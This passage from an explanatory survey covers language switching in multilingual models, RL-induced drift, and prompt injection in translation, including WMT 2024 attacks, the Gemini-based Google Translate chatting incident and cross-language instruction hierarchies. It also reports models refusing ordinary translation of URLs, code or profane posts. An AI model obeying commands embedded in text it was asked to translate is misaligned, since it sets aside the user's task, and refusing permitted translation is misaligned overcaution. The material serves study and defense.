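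Lee and colleagues trained the two models on about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a preferred answer in Korean and a rejected one in English. They then had the models answer 1,000 prompts three times each. The table gives OLMo 2 7B's share of answers in which more than 90 percent of sentences were Korean. A sentence counted as Korean if at least 90 percent of its words were. (The paper calls its measures LPR and WPR, but they differ from the pass rates of Marchisio and colleagues.)

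| Temperature | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2% | 99.7% | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 99.8% | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.5% | 96.8% | 52.1% | 96.8% |

ORPO worked extremely well, but ordinary fine-tuning on the Korean answers worked just as well, so the cure seems to have come from the Korean examples and not from ORPO's penalty. ORPO produced the largest gap in loss between Korean and mixed-language answers on a separate dataset, so the model had learned a stronger preference, but this made no visible difference to the language of its answers.

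Neither ORPO nor ordinary fine-tuning significantly reduced scores on a Korean knowledge test. DPO's weaker results may partly reflect its different training settings, including the batch size and number of steps. The experiment also covered only one language and two fairly small models. A penalty might matter more for a model that already writes good Korean but occasionally slips into another language.

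### Forgetting in English and answering in Chinese

Further training meant to remove knowledge from a model can also change the language it answers in. This training, called machine unlearning, makes the model forget particular facts, such as someone's personal details. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers do this only in English.

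The researchers invented 40 people with seven details each, such as birthday and religion, and wrote questions and answers about them in English, Chinese, German, Korean and Russian. They trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B until both had memorized nearly all of the 1,400 answers. Then they applied gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making chosen answers less likely, to some of the English answers. In a second method, they also trained the model to retain the other English answers.

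Afterwards, Qwen2 answered almost everything in Chinese. The researchers split its answers into short fragments and ran a language identifier on each. For questions in English, German and Russian, 100 percent of the fragments were in a language other than the question's, compared with 95.7 percent for Korean questions and zero for Chinese ones. Llama 2 stayed below 1 percent in every language.

The switch to Chinese made the unlearning look more successful than it was, because a Chinese answer to an English question scores zero on the usual metrics even if it reveals the fact. In English, Qwen2 scored zero on both the facts it should have forgotten and the facts it should have kept. When asked in Chinese, it still gave an exact match for 64 percent of the facts it should have forgotten.

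A plausible explanation is that the training suppressed answers in English but not in Chinese, which Qwen2 handles well. This doesn't explain why German, Korean and Russian questions also got Chinese answers. Hwang and colleagues conclude that developers have to apply unlearning in every language in which the model memorized the facts, and should judge answers by meaning, not wording.

### How rewarding correct answers changes the reasoning

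A reasoning model can write its reasoning in one language and its final answer in another. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) summarizes tests that Wang and colleagues ran in 18 languages. General-purpose models matched the user's language more than 95 percent of the time. Reasoning models matched it much less often, mainly because their written reasoning was in a different language. Their final answers followed a language instruction far more reliably than their reasoning did.

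Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives, for example, a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The software compares each attempt's reward, $r_i$, with the rest of the group:

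$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely, and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem written in Ukrainian. It reasons in Ukrainian four times and gets one answer right, and reasons in English four times and gets three right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so normalizing the rewards gives each right attempt +1 and each wrong one −1. The English attempts total +2 and the Ukrainian ones −2. Training therefore pushes the model towards English, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

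*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this cross-lingual collapse. The researchers trained three small models with GRPO on translated school arithmetic problems, using one language at a time. The table shows accuracy and the share of words in the training language before and after training.

| Language and model | Accuracy | Words in the training language |
|---|---|---|
| Korean, OLMo 2 1B | 6.6 → 46.5% | 93.7 → 14.3% |
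| Korean, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.7 → 42.2% | 96.7 → 94.3% |
| Ukrainian, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8 → 70.9% | 82.9 → 0.3% |
| Ukrainian, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 34.8 → 39.7% | 98.8 → 99.3% |
| Thai, Llama 3.2 3B | 58.3 → 74.6% | 94.2 → 84.1% |
| Thai, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 36.6 → 68.3% | 87.2 → 8.3% |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, switched to English from every language tested. Llama and Qwen both stayed in Chinese and Japanese, but Llama switched out of Ukrainian and Qwen switched out of Thai. Since neither model switched out of both, the amount of training data in a language evidently isn't the whole explanation.

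Accuracy rose most where the reasoning switched to English, and the researchers attribute these gains mainly to the model's stronger English reasoning. But switching wasn't always necessary. Llama gained 16 points in Thai while still writing mostly in Thai, nearly as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English.

Training on harder problems can trigger the collapse. After 2,000 training steps on the Korean arithmetic problems alone, 94.0 percent of Qwen's words on the arithmetic test were Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training, the Korean share fell to 14.5 percent and accuracy rose from 43.1 to 47.5 percent. On MATH500, a more difficult test, the Korean share fell from 86.5 to 2.1 percent and accuracy rose from 27.1 to 46.7 percent.

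The change also affected general-knowledge questions, although the training covered only maths. On these questions, Qwen used Korean for 71.6 percent of its words after the arithmetic training, but only 23.4 percent after the training with harder problems. Its accuracy was only slightly higher after the harder problems, at 33.4 percent compared with 31.5 percent.

### Does mixing languages help?

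Some reasoning models alternate between languages instead of switching permanently. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted switches between Chinese and English when models solved the MATH500 problems in Chinese. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages.

| Model | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
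| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruction-tuned) | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (reasoning) | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Instruction tuning made language mixing rarer, and reinforcement learning made it more common again. The mixing was mostly English appearing in Chinese reasoning. When the problems were in English, even QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on only 0.6 percent of them. The Chinese reasoning contained little English, because most switches covered only a word or phrase.

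Li and colleagues found several reasons why models switch languages. For example, the English word "undefined" is one token and less ambiguous than its Chinese equivalents, which take two. The models also used English for technical terms and set phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes they switched completely when they were stuck, but often still didn't produce a correct answer.

To test whether English was helping, the researchers blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from choosing English tokens when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages would help or harm. Using it to guide the model raised accuracy by up to 2.92 percentage points.

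The experiment shows that blocking English can hurt a model that has learned to use it, but it doesn't show that mixed reasoning is better in general. A model that has learned to check its work after writing "wait" may stop checking when it can't write the word, but a model trained from the start to reason in Chinese might not need the English word.

Later evidence for a benefit from spontaneous mixing is slight. *x1* (2026), which trains models to adapt their thinking to different languages and cultures, grouped answers by whether they mixed languages more or less than the original model's did. Answers that mixed more had a net benefit of 0.26 percent on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, compared with 0.21 percent for those that mixed less. On a set of competition problems, the figures were 0.85 and 0.11 percent. These are correlations, and the MGSM difference is too small to mean much.

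Deliberately mixing languages has had clearer results. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models on reasoning that was mostly in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. These models usually did better than models trained to reason only in English or only in Korean. Korean-only reasoning was clearly less accurate overall, but less so on questions about Korean culture. Keeping the Korean terms may help the model stay close to the user's question while it does the rest of its reasoning in English.

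English may also help because models make better use of reasoning in English. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted reasoning written in Swahili or Telugu into models' answers in other languages. The models were usually more accurate when the researchers had first translated the reasoning into English. The researchers attribute this to a bias towards English, although translation may also have clarified some passages.

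### Rewarding one language

Developers can stop the drift by rewarding a model for using the right language as well as for correct answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

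For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek tested the language-consistency reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Maths performance was comparable with the reward, and coding performance was slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning.

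R1 still switched languages in Li and colleagues' tests, and on more problems than R1-Zero did. They note that this contradicts DeepSeek's account and suggest that their use of greedy decoding may be the reason. The comparison also depends on the measure, because R1-Zero switched less often but wrote a larger share of its text outside Chinese. This suggests that it stayed in English longer after a switch.

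In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, a consistency reward almost completely prevented Llama's collapse in Ukrainian but modestly reduced accuracy. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports a better result for Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, which became much more consistent and lost little performance when trained with this kind of reward and a small amount of multilingual data. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend on the model and the training.

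How a reward combines language and correctness also matters. DeepSeek added its language score to the total whether or not the answer was correct. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) gave a language bonus only when the answer was correct, and the bonus was worth half as much as a correct answer. *LANG* (2026) was stricter, giving an attempt its single reward only if the answer was correct, the format was right, and both the reasoning and the answer were in the question's language.

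The table compares the three designs for a Korean question, assuming a correct answer is worth 1 and leaving out any reward for format.

| Attempt | Language score always added | Bonus only if correct | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in Korean | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, in English | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, in Korean | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first design, a wrong answer with Korean reasoning gets the same reward as a correct one with English reasoning. The second avoids this but still gives a substantial reward for a correct answer with English reasoning. The third removes that reward, but every attempt at a hard problem may then score zero, which gives GRPO no learning signal. *LANG* also gives the model hints adapted to each language, presumably in part to avoid these all-zero scores.

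*Think Natively* (2025) combines a consistency reward with a reward for matching the model's English reasoning on the same problem. The aim is to keep the strengths of the English reasoning when the model reasons in the user's language.

### Accuracy or readability?

A consistency reward acts during training, but a developer can also try to change the reasoning language of a finished model. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in 11 languages in *When Models Reason in Your Language*. Asking the model to reason in a particular language often failed. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in English about 97 percent of the time when asked in French to reason in French. It mostly used Chinese when asked in Japanese to reason in Japanese.

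They then started the model's reasoning for it with the sentence "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", translated into that language. The table shows the effect on two 32-billion-parameter models. A "match" means the reasoning was in the requested language. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and test | Match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 version, AIME | 46.3 → 97.9% | 25.5 → 17.0% |
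| DeepSeek-R1 version, GPQA | 42.3 → 96.6% | 40.3 → 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version, MGSM | 94.0 → 98.8% | 70.2 → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, AIME | 32.9 → 95.8% | 44.8 → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, GPQA | 32.8 → 94.7% | 53.6 → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1, MGSM | 83.1 → 98.6% | 75.4 → 71.9% |

The opening sentence controlled the language very well, but it made each model get about a third fewer answers right on the AIME. On the school maths problems in MGSM, accuracy fell little or not at all. Qi and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. This improved the language match but still lowered accuracy.

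More training seems to reduce the accuracy lost by reasoning in the prompt's language instead of English. Dobler and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles in 11 languages. They gave some versions a bonus for reasoning in English and others a bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language. In the languages seen in training, English reasoning was more accurate by an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap was wider in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in languages such as French and German. Individual models could also differ a lot from the average. On easy maths problems, the small Gemma 3 1B was more accurate when reasoning in English by 10 points or more after training in some single languages, such as Spanish and Thai, and by 6.6 points after training in all 11 languages at once.

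The small average gaps are encouraging, but the comparison probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. A model can't receive a bonus for a language it never uses, so the researchers tested the prompt-language bonus only where at least 2.5 percent of a model's initial reasoning was in that language. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already been trained further, this left only English and Chinese. The tests also differed from those of Qi and colleagues, so more training may not explain the whole improvement.

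Training a model to reason in one language can also make it use that language when the user writes in another. Models that had received the bonus in a single language were prompted in a language absent from their training. They reasoned in the training language 51.0 percent of the time and in the user's language only 35.0 percent. After training in all 11 languages, models consistently reasoned in the user's language, even when it was new to them.

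Whether the remaining loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on who needs to read the reasoning. A user who wants only the solution to a hard maths problem gains little from having the model reason in Thai, and the answer is less likely to be right. A student who wants to learn the method, or a professional who has to check an answer, may find English reasoning useless. Qi and colleagues argue that users can oversee a model through its reasoning only if they can read it.

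One compromise is to translate the reasoning afterwards, although translation errors could hide mistakes or introduce new ones. The choice of reasoning language also depends on the subject. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites research by Tam and colleagues in which making models reason in the user's language lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy problems but raised it on questions about culture. On cultural questions, users may therefore get both a readable explanation and a correct answer.

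## Why does a model obey, answer or copy text it was told to translate?

A prompted model receives its instructions and the text to translate as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat one part as instructions and the rest as text to translate, so if the text contains a question or a command, the model may answer or obey it instead.

Suppose a prompt asks for a German translation of "What is the capital of France?" The question in German is a plausible continuation, but so is "Paris", because answers often follow questions in ordinary text and instruction tuning adds many more examples of that pattern. The request for a translation usually makes the German question more likely than the answer, but it doesn't rule the answer out, so the model can still reply "Paris".

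The special markers in a chat template help, but they are tokens too, and the model has learned from examples how to respond to them. No separate mechanism stops a command in the user's section from affecting the output.

The model can't ignore what a command means when translating it. To translate "Close the window" into a language with a special verb form for orders, it has to represent the sentence as an order without carrying it out. A dedicated translation system has to do this too, but it was trained only to translate, so it has no other task to switch to.

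### Copying, answering, explaining and obeying

The phrase that GLM-130B copied in 2023 resembled a prompt template, but a model can also continue a source text that looks nothing like an instruction. *TIT* (2025), a paper on translating between programming languages, describes how StarCoder2-7B, a model for writing code, was asked to convert a Python function into Java and instead extended the function with a main method and test cases. All the general language models tested either continued the source code or left some of its syntax in the result, in 4 to 33 percent of cases. TransCoder, a model built for code translation, never did either. *TIT* attributes these errors to the source-language tokens in the prompt, which make the model more likely to write more of the same code.

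A question in the source text can prompt a model to answer it instead of translating it. *FILBENCH* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Philippine languages, includes a request to translate "Did you hear the lecture in that class yesterday? asked the student." into Filipino. SEA-LION v3 70B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, began with the Filipino for "OK, I've heard it" and then asked where it took place. The researchers classify this as overgeneration, meaning too much text, but it reads like a reply to the student. They examined 100 failed GPT-4o outputs and classified 47 as overgeneration. That category includes other kinds of rambling, so the count doesn't show how often GPT-4o answered a question.

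A model can also translate a text but add an answer to it. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) checked machine translations of a test for AI agents (*GAIA-v2-LILT*). One question meant to be in German came out in Italian, with the answer ("Honolulu, Quincy") included. This ruins the question, because an agent no longer has to find the answer.

The prompt's layout may have contributed to QwQ writing a paragraph about the purpose of science instead of a translation. In the example in *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs*, the Chinese sentence comes after the label "Source:", and the prompt then asks for a translation of "the following sentence", but nothing follows. QwQ's reasoning includes the remark that the source "says it's from a great scientist". It seems to have treated the sentence as a note about who wrote the text, then made up the missing text. The other models were given the same layout and mostly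 handled it, so the layout can't be the only cause.

A successful prompt injection may look just like ordinary task drift in the output, so researchers have to test the same text with and without the embedded command to tell the two apart.

### Do larger models resist embedded commands better?

Sun and Miceli-Barone made this comparison in 2024, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. They tested six model families: T5, FLAN-T5, GPT-3, InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. The models had 61 million to 175 billion parameters and translated between English and either German, French, Romanian or Russian.

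BLEU was a poor way to score the results. A good translation of the question about films banned in Australia scored 23, while a sentence that answered the question scored 39 because it shared more wording with the reference. The researchers instead counted how many outputs ended with a question mark, as every reference translation did. This check doesn't distinguish a translation from a copy, so Llama 2 often passed by repeating the English question, even though its BLEU scores without an example were below 10.

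On plain questions, larger models usually did better. With the added command, GPT-3 and InstructGPT did best at the second or third of four sizes when translating from English into German or French, then became much worse at the largest. The InstructGPT outputs for "Why do veins appear blue?", with German as the target language, show the pattern:

| Model size | Output |
|---|---|
| 350 million | A statement in English about blue veins |
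| 1.3 billion | The question in German |
| 6.7 billion | A clumsy German version of the question |
| 175 billion (text-davinci-001) | An answer in German |
| 175 billion (text-davinci-002 and 003) | The command and the question in German |

The last row is the intended result, since the command is part of the text.

Researchers call it inverse scaling when larger models perform worse than smaller ones. One plausible explanation is that small models can't follow the embedded command, while larger ones can but haven't learned to prioritize the developer's instruction. The two later models of the same size avoided the problem, so size doesn't make it inevitable. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that training on computer code or instruction tuning may have helped.

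The language of the question also mattered. The table shows the average share of outputs that ended with a question mark.

| Direction | Plain question | With the command |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

The researchers suggest that English questions caused more failures because a question is more distracting in a language the model handles better. The averages are not directly comparable, because T5 and FLAN-T5 translated only from English, but the researchers describe the effect as consistent across model families and sizes.

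### The WMT 2024 test suite

These models are old, and none was a commercial translation service. Later in 2024, Miceli-Barone and Sun extended the test through WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which lets researchers add special test sets to its main competition. Their test suite covered all of that year's language pairs.

It had a set of plain questions and five kinds of attack. One attack used a direct command. The other four made the input look as if the translation was finished and a new task had begun. They differed in whether they included a worked example of the new task, and whether they were written in plain text or JSON, a format for structured data.

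The researchers compared each output with a reference translation and a list of plausible answers. They also checked its language and had GPT-4o mini classify it as a translation, an answer or something else. The table shows the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o mini classified as answers.

| Input | General-purpose models | Language models tuned for translation | Online services | Other systems |
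|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Direct command | 46 | 26 | 14 | 22 |
| New task | 39 | 31 | 32 | 30 |
| New task with example | 36 | 27 | 28 | 23 |
| New task in JSON | 13 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| New task with example in JSON | 22 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The general-purpose models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B, were the most vulnerable to a direct command. They also did worse than online services on the question-mark check. With the direct command, 38 percent of their outputs lacked a final question mark, compared with 6 percent for online services.

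The results for the plain-text "new task" attacks are less reliable. For the version without an example, GPT-4o mini classified 32 percent of the online services' outputs as answers, yet 92 percent of their outputs ended with a question mark. At least 24 percent were therefore classified as answers despite ending with a question mark, which is unusual for an answer. Some of these were probably translations that GPT-4o mini misclassified, so the online services may not have lost their advantage.

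Other conclusions in the paper also need care. Its combined score for "successful attacks" averages 0.27 on plain questions, which contain no attack, so it isn't a success rate. JSON attacks led to outputs that were neither translations nor answers about as often (27 percent without an example) as the plain-text versions did (26 percent), although the researchers write that JSON attacks tended to make systems produce irrelevant text. They also report that better translation systems resisted attacks better, but translation quality explained only 14 percent of the variation in the attack score.

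The effect of writing an attack in English differed between general-purpose models and online services. For Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, the researchers tried the attacks in the expected source language and in English. General-purpose models answered the direct command 23 percentage points less often when it was in English, the opposite of what the earlier study would suggest. Online services were less robust to the "new task" attacks in English, largely because fewer of their outputs were in the target language. The services may have failed to translate English text when they expected Czech or Japanese.

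The test suites in the 2025 proceedings covered subjects such as gender, legal texts and sports terminology, but not prompt injection. For the 2026 conference, WMT (2026) invited contributors to supply a custom prompt with each source text. A new edition could therefore compare how well different translation instructions resist the same attack.

### Google Translate in February 2026

In December 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced that Google was adding Gemini to its translation service. About two months later, a Tumblr user found that Google Translate would sometimes answer questions instead of translating them. Users triggered this by entering a question in a language such as Chinese and adding an instruction in English, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*.

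Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that Google Translate described itself instead of translating "What is your purpose?" This happened only in the new Advanced mode, and switching to Classic mode avoided it. Google had not commented by February 9. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* reports that the fault mostly affected certain languages, such as Chinese and Japanese.

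The fault appeared inconsistently. On February 7, one tester got correct answers to simple questions about arithmetic and capital cities, but got an answer to a question about whether the system was conscious only about half the time. Other people couldn't reproduce the behavior. Some got the English instruction back unchanged, and one got an answer in a desktop browser but not when the browser identified itself as a phone. On February 10, another user couldn't reproduce it in any mode. Google may have been running different models for different users, or may have started to fix the fault, but both explanations are guesses.

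Users also speculated about which model they were talking to. The system's answers identified it as Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large language model trained by Google, but The Decoder warns that such claims are unreliable. Some users inferred a small Gemini model from the year the system gave, while others suspected an older type of translation model. The system's claims to be conscious are no more reliable. One answer about its appearance left a blank for the hair color, so at least some answers were apparently samples of what a person might write.

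The tester concluded that training a model for translation doesn't create a firm boundary between text and instructions. The WMT results make this plausible, but the episode alone can't establish it, because neither the exact model nor its training is public. The episode also can't show how much robustness Google Translate lost in the move to Gemini. The online services in the WMT test were anonymous, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

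### Does an instruction carry more weight in English?

A model could resist embedded commands by ranking instructions by source. In a common scheme, called an instruction hierarchy, the developer's system prompt outranks the user's message, which outranks text from tools such as web search. The ranking should not depend on the language an instruction is written in.

In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (July 2026), Moon, Hwang and Jung tested whether this was true. They gave 13 models conflicting instructions in every combination of English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese, with 78,894 test items in total. Some conflicts concerned the format of an answer, the persona the model should adopt, or access to a protected response. In others, the higher-ranking instruction asked the model to translate a passage and the lower-ranking one asked it to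 answer a question about the passage.

Their measure is the hierarchy compliance rate:

$$\text{HCR} = \frac{\text{score with the conflicting instruction}}{\text{score without it}}$$

If a model translates 90 percent of passages correctly without a conflict and 45 percent with one, its HCR is 50 percent. Dividing by the first score prevents poor translation ability from counting as disobedience. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over all four kinds of conflict.

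| Model | All languages | Higher-ranking instruction in English | Lower-ranking instruction in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.1% | 91.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 71.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.0% | 55.5% | 50.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.3% | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.0% | 20.0% | 18.7% |

The differences between models are much larger than those between languages. GPT-5 almost always followed the higher-ranking instruction, while Qwen3-30B rarely did.

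Most of the other models did better when English was used at the top of the hierarchy, in the system prompt, and worse when it was used at the bottom, in the tool's text. Across all 13 models, the average HCR was 65.6 percent with an English system prompt and Hindi tool text, and 51.1 percent with the languages reversed. Models that are good at following English instructions apparently also have more trouble ignoring them.

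Other languages had the same double effect in models that specialize in them. Qwen3-30B followed higher-ranking instructions more often when they were in Chinese, but it also had more trouble overriding lower-ranking instructions in Chinese. Mistral Small showed the same pattern with German, Spanish and French.

Models also complied more often when the two instructions were in different languages, by an average of 3.0 percentage points. The gain appeared in 12 of the 13 models. Moon and colleagues suggest that the change of language helps a model distinguish the instructions, but they did not test this explanation. The gain is too small to serve as a defense.

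The conflict between translating and answering was the hardest of the four. Across the six models in the table, the HCR was about 46 percent, so the competing question cut successful translations by more than half. The rate rose from 43.8 to 50.5 percent when the translation instruction was in English instead of Hindi, and fell from 49.9 to 42.1 percent when the competing question was in English instead of Hindi.

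The benchmark doesn't cover another difficulty with embedded commands. A model given conflicting instructions can leave the lower-ranking one out of its response, but a translator has to translate every command in the source text.

### Which defenses work?

Developers can put delimiters, such as quotation marks or tags, around the source text to show where it begins and ends. This might have prevented QwQ's misreading, but a model may still obey a command between the delimiters. If the source text contains the same symbols, its end is also ambiguous unless the software replaces them.

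Putting instructions and text in separate sections of the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sun and Miceli-Barone tested Llama 2 Chat with the translation instruction in the system section and the question in the user's section. The middle-sized model still did clearly worse than the smaller and larger ones when the question came with a command. The study didn't test the same prompt without this separation, so it doesn't show how much the separation helped.

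It is easy to add an instruction to treat the input purely as text, but models don't reliably ignore material when told to. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models unusual definitions of familiar words and told them either to use or to ignore the definitions. Some models used a definition even when told to ignore it, and without reasoning enabled, no wording guaranteed that models would use one when asked. The paper recommends leaving unsuitable definitions out of the prompt, but a translator can't leave out a sentence of the source text. The irrelevant Hindi sentence that changed the language of Llama 3.1's answers also contained an instruction to ignore it.

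Worked examples in the prompt help some models. With one example, Llama 2 produced a question mark for nearly every plain question, and its larger versions no longer did much worse than the smaller ones when the text contained a command. Miranda and colleagues found that one example generally improved Filipino translation. However, Llama 2 Chat did worse with an example. The general-purpose models in the WMT test were given four examples and still answered 46 percent of the questions that came with a direct command.

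*TIT* offers a more thorough solution for programming languages. It replaces the source code with a written description of its grammatical structure, so the model no longer sees the tokens that can lead it to continue the code. This method has no obvious equivalent for ordinary prose, because a description that kept everything a translator needs would also keep the command.

Training can make the separation stronger. Moon and colleagues cite a method called Instructional Segment Embedding, which labels each part of the prompt inside the model as a system instruction, a user message or data. It improved results on tests of instruction priority, but those tests didn't cover conflicts between languages. GPT-5's scores show that a general-purpose model can rank instructions very reliably, but the study doesn't identify what in its training made the difference.

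Training a language model specifically for translation also reduces the risk, as the WMT results for direct commands indicate, but the model may then ignore legitimate instructions. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) gave Tower-7B, a translation-tuned version of Llama 2, different guidelines for translating social media posts, and its translations changed little. This may be unacceptable to a company that wants a particular tone or a fixed set of technical terms.

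A conventional translation model goes further, because it has no way to receive instructions. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, a 2026 study of translation for particular audiences, shows what this can cost. It compared NLLB, a dedicated model from Meta, with language models of three sizes, and used Gemini 3 Flash to rate the translations:

- The language model with 4 billion parameters scored 11.6 points below NLLB.
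- The one with 12 billion was about level with NLLB.
- The one with 27 billion was better in every language, and with instructions about the audience its lead grew to 9.6 points for translation quality and 18.7 for suitability.

NLLB is therefore a sensible choice over a small language model when the text comes from strangers and nobody needs to adjust the style. Instructions even made the smallest language model worse in some cases, such as when it wrote Indonesian instead of Javanese. But a conventional translation model can still produce off-target output, and replacing a large language model with one may make every translation worse to prevent a fairly rare failure.

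Developers can also check the output before anyone uses it. For their agent test, Kim and colleagues used a language identifier, searched each translated question for its known answer, and confirmed that numbers and web addresses had survived. Language models and human reviewers then looked for subtler errors. Everyday translation has no list of known answers, but software can still compare question marks, numbers and length with the source. These checks would catch many cases where the model answered a question instead of translating it. They would probably miss cases where it obeyed a command, if the output was in the right language and about as long as a translation.

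## Why do models add commentary, refuse or break the requested format?

Instruction tuning teaches a chatbot to be helpful in conversation, which can include explaining a translation, offering alternatives or declining the request. Asking for only the translation removes most of the commentary, and developers can force a model's output to follow a valid format. Neither step guarantees that the content is correct or in the right language.

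### Refusals and comments in translation

Briakou and colleagues examined translations by eight general-purpose models from the 2024 WMT competition, in eight language pairs. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the outputs, and a manual check suggested about 90 percent of the cases it flagged were real. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the wordiest translator, followed by Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 and Cohere's Aya 23 added almost nothing.

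Refusals were the most common problem. Of these, 68 percent involved social media posts and 3 percent involved news. Claude was especially likely to refuse harmful or copyrighted material. Gemini and Mistral Large tended to refuse text that wasn't ordinary language, such as web addresses, emojis and code. The right response to a web address is usually to copy it.

Comments appeared mainly when the source text was short. In 83 percent of these outputs, the model offered several translations, but scoring software treats the whole reply as a single translation.

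To measure the effect on scores, the researchers removed every source text that had triggered a refusal or comment from any model, less than 13 percent of the total. Gemini then placed in the top-scoring group for six of the eight languages, up from two. Its automatic error score for Czech fell from 2.73 to 1.71, while GPT-4's stayed almost the same. Human ratings for German changed similarly. The raters had marked the extra text as an addition, an omission or a failure to translate, with penalties from 5 to 25 points.

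Briakou and colleagues conclude that current evaluations penalize wordy models unfairly. That is convincing when a model adds a note to a good translation, but a refusal gives the user no translation and deserves a low score. Removing the texts Gemini had trouble with was also likely to improve its ranking. A fairer evaluation would extract the translation from the commentary and count refusals as failures.

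Instructions can make refusals more common. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to translate social media posts, with and without guidelines on slang, spelling and similar matters. On one set of French posts, the model refused 3 percent of requests without guidelines and up to 8 percent with them. The researchers think this is probably because all the guidelines included an instruction to preserve profanity, but they did not test that instruction separately from the other eleven.

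Gemma 2 9B censored the posts less visibly, by choosing milder words. It translated a vulgar French complaint about being woken up as "a rough awakening". With the guidelines, Gemma kept the vulgarity in this case, but it sometimes added swear words that weren't in the source. Neither problem would show up in a count of refusals.

### "Only output the target text"

Qian and Scherrer tested how much prompt wording matters by comparing three prompts on 3,000 texts in each of 22 language pairs. The bare prompt added only language labels to the text, as in "English: [text] Czech:". The second was an instruction to "translate the following English into Czech", and the third added "and only output the target text". The table shows the clean translation rate, the share of outputs in which their software found neither explanations nor the wrong language.

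| Model | Labels only | "Translate" | "Only output" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 30.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.4% | 72.0% | 90.9% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 83.4% | 68.3% | 96.4% |
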